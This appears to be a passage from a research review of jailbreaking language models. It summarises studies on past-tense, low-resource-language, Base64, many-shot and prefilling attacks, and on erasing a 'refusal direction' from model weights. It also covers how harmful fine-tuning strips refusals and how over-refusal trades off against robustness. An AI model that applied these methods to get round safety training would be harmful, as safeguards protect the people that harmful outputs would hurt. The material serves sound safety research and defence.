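Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models becomes better at breaking the safeguards of the others. Some evidence supports this. Their reasoning models succeeded with just a prompt, where attackers in 2023 needed a purpose-built program. In Chao's comparison, Mixtral jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of requests, while Vicuna, the smaller model, succeeded on 78% when it was the attacker. Only recent models could have carried out *Claudini*'s experiments.

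But general capability predicts the ranking poorly within each of these studies. GPT-3.5 was the largest of Chao's three attackers and the worst, at 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that its safety training got in the way and that it was harder to keep to the required format. Among Hagendorff's attackers, DeepSeek-R1 reached a top score on 90% of requests across all targets and Grok 3 Mini on 87%, but Qwen3 235B on only 13%. The Qwen model kept revealing its plan to the target, and sometimes dropped its role and argued for safety. In *Claudini*, the algorithm from Kimi K2.6, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.5's algorithm did much worse than either, and GLM-5.1's did worse than the best existing method with tuned settings.

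These cases suggest that an attacker must be willing to attack and disciplined enough to stay in the role, and that capability guarantees neither. Specialised training can also make up for size, as it did for the 1-billion-parameter investigators. None of the studies isolates the effect of capability, which would require testing attackers of several sizes from one family, all with their refusals removed, against the same targets. Stronger models plausibly make stronger attackers on average, but the size of the effect will remain unknown until someone runs that comparison on current models. Developers also can't rely on the best models' refusals to keep attack tools scarce, because weaker, more compliant models have already worked well enough against many targets.

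## Does refusal training hold on requests unlike those it was trained on?

Most automated attacks disguise a harmful request so that the model answers what it would have refused in plain words. Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the ways to phrase a harmful request. It will reliably refuse the rest only if it generalises from that sample. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why models often fail to generalise this way, and many later studies start from their account.

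### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Training rewards a chat model for predicting text, following instructions and avoiding harm. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where a prompt sets these aims against each other. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. It is then unlikely to refuse, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the text it learned from. The attack got answers to 22% of harmful requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when the required opening was only a greeting and 3% for the plain requests. Another attack gave the model rules against the usual wording of refusals. It succeeded on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

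Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, which leaves the model with abilities that refusal training didn't cover. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. When Wei and colleagues used Base64 for both the request and the answer, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, which doesn't show better training, because its response was unclear in 91% of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that it couldn't understand the encoded text.

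"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested 30 methods on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, with responses labelled by hand. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, however poor. The strongest method combined several simple attacks and succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% to Claude. On 317 new requests that both models had refused when asked directly, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model.

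Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone would not remove either weakness. The method OpenAI used to train GPT-4's predecessors rewards a model for staying close to its pretrained version, so a larger model trained the same way has the same conflicting aims. Refusal training also has to cover more abilities in a larger model, as the Base64 results illustrate. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

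The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' training data. Their best attacks also exploited both causes at once. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats their explanation as a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for many failures are poorly understood. Three later lines of research test generalisation more directly by changing one feature of a request at a time.

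### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) changed requests much less than an encoding does. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request on each target model and counted the attack on that request as successful if at least one drew a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense.

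| Target | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, second judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

GPT-4 judged the results except in the fourth column, where Llama 3 70B did. The attack was effective according to both judges. Repeated attempts explain only part of its success, since a single rewording worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o.

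Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the difference between the tenses. Refusal training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical acts than about past ones, or models may treat questions about history as more benign. The reasoning summaries from OpenAI's o1 models fit the second explanation. The models often identified a request as potentially harmful but answered it because it was historical. Many of these answers were too general to help an attacker much, so the success rates for o1 probably overstate the danger.

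For most models, the attack almost always worked on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on those about harassment or sexual content. The latter tend to contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

Retraining closed the gap quickly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They added varying amounts of ordinary conversation to the training data to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

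| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 5% mix stopped the attack, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off. They tested the retrained models only on direct and past-tense requests, so the results don't show whether the models had learned anything about other rewordings. No one seems to have published a re-test of the attack on the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

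### Languages with little training data

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated the AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, but 53% did in Zulu. An attacker who could choose among four languages with little available text (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) would have succeeded on 79% of the requests, compared with 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with plenty.

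Souly and colleagues found the Scots Gaelic answers mostly vacuous or incoherent, so these figures are a poor measure of harm. The refusal rates are better evidence of generalisation. GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in English and Italian and 96% in Mandarin, but only 17% in Zulu and 5% in Hmong. Refusal therefore carried over well to some other languages, even though developers concentrate their safety training on English. Poor comprehension explains part of the drop in the languages where it did not. Two-thirds of the Hmong responses were unclear, and GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request.

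Poor comprehension can't be the whole explanation for why models refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training text, while still answering harmless ones. The models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, even where refusal failed. Recognition of harm therefore seems to carry over to these languages better than refusal does.

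Developers have had three years to respond to the translation attack. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translation alone no longer works reliably. Conversations over several turns in four low-resource languages still worked, producing harmful responses 59.5% of the time in automated tests and 77.08% when people conducted the attack. Replacing machine translation with human translators raised success by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu, so some of the apparent safety in those languages came from bad translation. Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted best among the models tested, which included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. These three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a recent test across 12 Indic languages in which safety was still steadily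 weaker in languages with fewer resources.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Unlike past-tense questions and translations, many-shot jailbreaking leaves the request unchanged. The attacker puts a long fictitious conversation before it, in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that five of these exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make five models from four developers give harmful answers on a personality questionnaire.

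The examples in the prompt needn't be about the same topic as the request. Anil and colleagues left out every example about deception and still got Claude to help with deception, as long as the other examples covered a range of topics. Examples from a single unrelated topic didn't work. So someone who lacks dangerous knowledge can still build the prompt.

The attack's effect follows a power law in the number of examples, n:

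−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer, and E is the average over requests. C sets how resistant the model is at the start, α how quickly the examples wear that resistance down, and K is any resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds. (The similar law in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* counts separate attempts instead.)

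Anil and colleagues then measured how training changed the curve. Ordinary refusal training raised C but did not change α. They next trained models directly against the attack, teaching them to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning again raised C without reducing α.

Suppose that K is 0 and a model starts with C = 7 and α = 0.5. Training could either double C or cut α to 0.1. The table gives the probability of a harmful answer to a typical request, using these made-up values.

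| Examples in the prompt | Before training (C = 7, α = 0.5) | C doubled (C = 14, α = 0.5) | Curve flattened (C = 7, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.00008% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 70% | 50% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 87% | 6.2% |

Doubling C makes a harmful answer about 1,100 times less likely when the prompt contains one example, but the attacker can restore a 50% chance of a harmful answer by using 400 examples instead of 100. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 here. Flattening the curve does nothing against the one-example prompt, but the attacker would then need about ten billion examples to reach 50%. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore choose to double C, which is the weaker defence against long prompts.

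Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the delay might be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but note that the longest prompts models could take grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. Attackers can also shorten the prompt by combining attacks. When Anil and colleagues added Wei's attack based on an agreeable opening to the many-shot prompt, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tested.

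The attack is hard to train away because it uses an ability that people want models to have. In Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues attribute the attack's success to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and so had a higher α, which supports Wei and colleagues' doubts about scale.

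A later experiment did flatten the curve. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. Some of these attacks contained 49 or more examples, compared with at most ten in Anil's training. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly vulnerable, while attacks on the retrained model almost never succeeded. The slope shrank on all four test sets, two of which came from sources absent from the training data, and nearly disappeared on most of them. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

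So fine-tuning can flatten the curve, and training on longer attacks may explain the different result. But Ackerman and Panickssery studied only one small model. On the test set where some slope remained, they projected that jailbreaks would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in a long-context model's input.

### Does patching one attack protect against its relatives?

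Wei and colleagues had already found that training a model against one kind of attack didn't protect it from others. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Claude even refused a harmless request when it was put in the same role-play prompt. Between them, other attacks still succeeded on all 32 requests.

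OpenAI's models have a similar history. When Yong and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Base64 succeeded on 0.2% of requests and the agreeable opening on 2.5%, far below Wei's figures from the spring. The test sets differ, but Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against these attacks. A popular role-play prompt still succeeded on 56% of requests, and translation into Zulu on about half. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG suffixes. Rewording requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98%.

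Patching attacks one at a time may also leave a model vulnerable to combinations of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that techniques a model resists separately can still succeed when combined, because its safety training did not cover the combination. Wei's strongest attacks were combinations of this kind.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) tests an attack related to many-shot jailbreaking. It places a harmful goal inside a long, harmless text on a related theme, with no examples of compliance, and finds that the length alone weakens refusals. Training a model to resist a series of harmful examples would not obviously help against this attack.

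The clearest measurement comes from AlphaSteer, a defence that steers a model's internal activations instead of retraining it to refuse. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trained AlphaSteer on different sets of attacks against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After training on GCG alone, the average harmfulness score on five other attack types was 32 out of 100. Adding two of those types to the training brought their scores below 5, but the other three averaged 30. PAIR's score barely changed until the training included PAIR.

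*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports the opposite for a defence that rescales selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens it draws on. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% after training on three attack families. In both cases, it wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. This fits the finding on low-resource languages, since a defence can generalise widely if the model already recognises disguised harm and the defence uses that recognition. However, rejecting known attack families is an easier test than facing an attacker who adapts to the defence.

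Many open models remain vulnerable even to known attacks. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested four with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. All four refused every plain request when they always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then applied 18 known jailbreak templates to each request and sampled 100 responses per template. On three of the models, every request succeeded at least once. With 1,800 responses per request, errors in judging the responses could produce some of these successes, but they are unlikely to explain the result. For the two Qwen models, the estimated probability of a harmful continuation rose from 0.4% for a plain request to about 90% under the most effective template.

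### Have broader data and larger models helped?

Wei and colleagues may be too pessimistic, because developers now train on far more varied requests and a more capable model should be better at recognising the real purpose of a disguised request. Some evidence supports this. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model. In the multi-turn tests of *Automating Deception* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 0.20% of requests about illegal activities and none of the offensive ones.

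Progress has been uneven across developers. In the same tests, GPT-4o mini complied with 0.70% of the illegal requests when they were sent alone and 33.5% when they were sent with the earlier turns of the conversation. The GPT-5 series showed a similar but less extreme pattern.

Increasing model size has not always helped. In *JailMeter*'s tests, smaller models were sometimes harder to jailbreak because they couldn't follow complicated attack instructions. Base64 attacks had failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo for the same reason. Better comprehension helps a model recognise a disguised harmful request, but it also lets the model understand disguised requests that would have confused a weaker one.

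Published attacks may succeed less often on newer models because those models generalise better, or simply because developers trained on those attacks. An attack that is new to both generations of model separates these explanations more cleanly, and rewording requests in the past tense was such an attack in 2024. GCG suffixes developed on Vicuna, an older attack, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense requests, however, succeeded more often on GPT-4o (88%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (74%). This favours training on known attacks over broad generalisation as the explanation, at least for OpenAI's models of that period.

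There is little comparable evidence on the newest models. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested three models with five attack conversations each. Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken in two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. These numbers are too small to rank the models, and Gemini faced fewer attacks because the attacker model sometimes refused to write them. But one request succeeded on both Claude and Gemini in the first round by posing as graduate-level research. This is one of the oldest disguises and a textbook example of competing objectives.

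*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses Google DeepMind's Gemini and Gemma models to test a method that trains directly for generalisation. It collects cases in which a model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version of it, and trains the model to treat both alike. The training set holds only 830 to 1,330 such cases, and the tests use jailbreaks from other collections. A model that learned to see through disguises in general, and not just those in its training set, would not need a separate patch for each new one.

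## What does refusal training change inside the model?

When a model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version, its replies often don't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers who have a model's weights can compare it with the pretrained model it came from, or measure and alter its activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Their results suggest that refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answer, and that it does so through a few internal signals that anyone with the weights can switch off. Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

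### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two safety-trained chat models, the smallest Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, with the pretrained base models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, and gave each answer to both models one token at a time. At every position k they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

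D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v | x, y_<k) × log[p_chat(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k)]

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the chat model gave them probabilities of 99% and 1% and the base model gave them 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 2.2. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would be 0.

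In both model families, the chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

A few tokens are enough to make a model look safe because a pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 requests with one of two stock phrases. Starting the base model's answers with a refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

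Ordinary training gives the model little reason to learn more than this. People don't naturally write example answers that start to help with a crime and then break off. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model itself produces, and once these nearly all open with a refusal, harmful continuations hardly ever occur and so earn no penalty. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is

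P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(h_2, h_3, … | x, h_1),

so training can bring it close to zero through the first factor alone. An attacker who gets past the first token faces only the second factor.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic also offered prefilling to Claude's users as a way to steer its answers. GCG suffixes and Wei's agreeable openings use the prompt to get the model to write a compliant opening itself. Random sampling can also produce one by chance, when the first token drawn doesn't belong to a refusal.

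The likelihood of such an accident varies widely between models that all refuse. Kapoor and colleagues traced the most probable continuations of each request, had a judge model label them, and added up the probability of the harmful ones. For plain requests, the total was 21.1% on a Mistral model and 0.4% on the two Qwen models. But the Qwen models were still vulnerable to attacks. Under the most effective jailbreak templates, both had higher totals than Mistral's 78.2%.

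### Training refusals to go deeper

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the model refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The harmful part ran for up to 100 tokens, and they left it out half the time. They also trained the model to keep its original answers to harmless instructions.

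| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prefilling tests were the easiest because their openings were no longer than those used in training. GCG attacks, which were not included in training, still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. Qi and colleagues warn that future adaptive attacks may defeat the method.

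*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly deepened the effect of safety training in three models by training them in stages. It measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as after standard preference training, and the models resisted prefilling better. So shallowness seems to result from how developers usually train models, and different training can reduce it.

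### A direction for refusal

The first tokens of an answer depend on the activations the model has computed by the end of the prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there for whatever decides between refusing and answering. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

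An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so r is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers computed one arrow for each layer and each formatting token between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They kept the arrow that best controlled refusals on other instructions and called it the refusal direction.

The researchers tested the direction r on 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Erasing r means removing from every activation the part that points along r. With r erased, the models answered harmful requests they had refused before. When the researchers added r to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

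Editing a model's weights can make the erasure permanent. Arditi and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, without using any examples of harmful answers. On HarmBench requests, the edited 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time. The edited Llama 2 model of the same size did so 22.6% of the time with Meta's default safety instructions in the prompt and 79.9% without them. The 79.9% figure matters more, because anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the instructions.

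In the largest model of each family, the edit changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Refusal can therefore be removed with little effect on most of what these models can do.

Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study a GCG suffix on the smallest Qwen model. With the suffix attached, activations at the end of a harmful prompt aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as on harmless prompts. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the GCG suffix. The researchers studied only one such suffix on one model and don't claim a full explanation.

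### More than one direction

Arditi's title is stronger than the experiments support. They show that erasing one direction disables refusal, but they don't rule out other directions that would do the same. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to find directions that produce refusals when added, remove them when erased, and leave answers to harmless requests alone.

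They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture, in positive amounts, of a few basic directions at right angles to each other:

r = λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0.

All the tested models had cones of up to five dimensions, though in the larger cones more of the sampled directions had little effect. Within the Qwen2.5 family, bigger models supported cones with more dimensions.

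Directions at right angles might still be different ways of reaching the same mechanism. Erasing one often weakened another in later layers, because the layers between them mix the signals. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay equally strong at every layer when the others are erased, and found several. On the smallest Gemma 2 model, erasing more of these independent directions together raised the attack success rate, and erasing four or more raised it above the rate for Arditi's direction. Erasing several of Arditi's directions, taken from different layers, produced no such increase. This is good evidence for multiple mechanisms, but the count is probably incomplete because the search used the same target responses for every direction.

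*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports both accounts. It compares 11 categories of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear, and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. But steering a model along any of the directions produces the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all the refusals share, alongside others that shape the style of each refusal. A single direction may therefore be enough to make a model refuse more or less often, but removing or monitoring all refusals would require more than that one direction.

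The refusal signal is also spread across the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired harmful questions with harmless ones that differed only in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused. Across 40 pairs, copying worked best in the middle layers just after the key word, and less well at the end of the prompt, where Arditi's team had looked.

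The signal's location matters for suffix attacks. A chat model processes text from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations already computed for the request before it. Hu and colleagues found that the signal at the request often persisted when a GCG suffix had suppressed the signal at the end of the prompt.

### Registering harm without refusing

The signal that persists may indicate harm, which is not necessarily the same as a signal to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two signals are separate in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

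One study examined harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last formatting token before the model's reply, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So activations at the earlier position mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the later position mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. When the researchers left out the formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%.

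Grouping activations shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues added an experiment in which the two signals should have opposite effects. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The normal reply is "no", which is also how a refusal might begin. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "yes", but pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "no". The harmfulness direction therefore affected the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction acted more directly on the reply.

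If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues report that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. If suffixes act only on refusal, that would also explain a discrepancy that Arditi and colleagues noted. Their suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but earlier work on representation engineering by Zou and others had found that suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness. The failures in low-resource languages fit the same pattern, since activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

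The separation also appears partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, inserts them into the answer, and reads the activations there. These activations make harmful and harmless answers easier to tell apart as the answers get longer. Activations at the answer's own tokens give a much weaker signal. A model tricked into starting a harmful answer may therefore carry increasingly clear information that the answer is harmful and still continue it.

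The fix a developer needs depends on whether the model detects the harm in a disguised request. If it doesn't, it needs better recognition. If it does but answers anyway, it lacks the link from recognition to refusal, and a monitor that reads the model's harm signal directly might catch what the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, and it matched or beat Meta's Llama Guard 3 across the jailbreaks they tested.

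The harm signal separates sets of plainly harmful requests from ordinary ones, but it could partly track topic or wording, so Zhao and colleagues' description of it as the model's "belief" may be too strong. It also can't help when the model fails to interpret a request. Hu and colleagues report encoded requests as a boundary case for their activation-based detector.

### Why a little fine-tuning weakens refusals

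In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on a few harmful examples could undo its refusals at negligible cost. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken its refusals, so the many companies that fine-tune models for their own purposes might make them less safe without meaning to.

The 2024 paper argues that fine-tuning can quickly undo refusal training because of "shallow alignment", meaning that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its errors were greatest on the first few tokens of each answer because refusal training had made those tokens unlikely. Training adjusts a model most where its errors are greatest, so fine-tuning changed the opening tokens first. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after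 two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues restrained the changes to the first five tokens. They multiplied the training signal at each position t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t × Δ_t),

where σ is the logistic function, Δ_t is the log-probability of the training token under the original chat model minus its log-probability under the model in training, and β_t sets the strength of the restraint. At the start Δ_t is 0 and the weight is 1. Once the new model makes a token about seven times as likely as the original did, Δ_t is −2. With β_t = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight then falls to about 0.04. With β_t = 0.1, the value for later tokens, it is still 0.9.

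| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, restrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The figures are the percentages of answers that were harmful after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they were 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma. Protecting five tokens preserved most refusals, which supports the explanation. The models learned the harmless tasks nearly as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, except that Llama 2 scored 37.4% in mathematics instead of 41.7%.

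Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals much less than fine-tuning on harmful data, and the size of the effect depended on the model and the task. Training on conversation summaries noticeably weakened Llama 2's refusals but hardly affected Gemma's. Fine-tuning therefore does not always make a model unsafe.

The restraint can protect a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers for customers, but not an open-weight model, whose users can choose ordinary fine-tuning. The deeper refusal training reduced the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

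Zhao and colleagues later fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed. This suggests that the models still represented these instructions as harmful even though they no longer refused them. A monitor that reads this signal could therefore keep working after fine-tuning removes refusals, as long as whoever runs the model leaves the monitor on.

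### Do frontier models work the same way?

No one has published comparable measurements for leading closed models, because outsiders lack the weights. Arditi and colleagues say their findings may not generalise to proprietary models or to larger ones. They tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the evidence for shallow alignment, cones and separate harmfulness signals comes from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

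In Arditi's study, one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 models, which came from five families and had gone through two types of safety training. This consistency gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms in other models. Zhan and others also reported in 2023 that they had removed the protections of GPT-4, a closed model, through fine-tuning.

There are also reasons to expect differences. Developers have known about shallow alignment since 2024 and may have trained against it. Larger models may also have more ways to produce a refusal, judging by Wollschläger's results. A reasoning model's first tokens go to its scratchpad rather than its answer, so a refusal can depend on much more text. Summaries of the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models often described a past-tense request as potentially harmful, yet the models answered it as history. This suggests that reasoning models can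 still recognise harm without refusing, although the evidence doesn't come from their activations.

### Could training remove the weakness entirely?

The experiments describe how particular models fail. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, ask whether the architecture itself makes such failures hard to avoid. They treat a prompt as a table of numbers X that can vary continuously, and a jailbreak as a path from the plain request to its disguised version. Some small changes to X alter how harmful the request appears to the model, while others leave that unchanged. If refusal depended only on perceived harm, changes that left it alone could never move the model towards answering. Changes that do so are what Chen and colleagues call "refusal-escape directions":

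R = P(Jᵀ Y)

Y is the direction in the model's final activations that separates answering from refusing, and J describes how small changes in the prompt affect those activations. Jᵀ Y is then the change to the prompt that moves the model most efficiently towards answering. P removes the part of that change that would alter the perceived harm. If anything remains, an attacker can use it to move the model towards answering without altering the perceived harm.

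Chen and colleagues prove that R is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Some come from parts that training can't freely adjust, such as the steps that rescale activations between layers. To make R vanish, the attention and feed-forward layers must cancel those contributions while still producing good answers to harmless requests.

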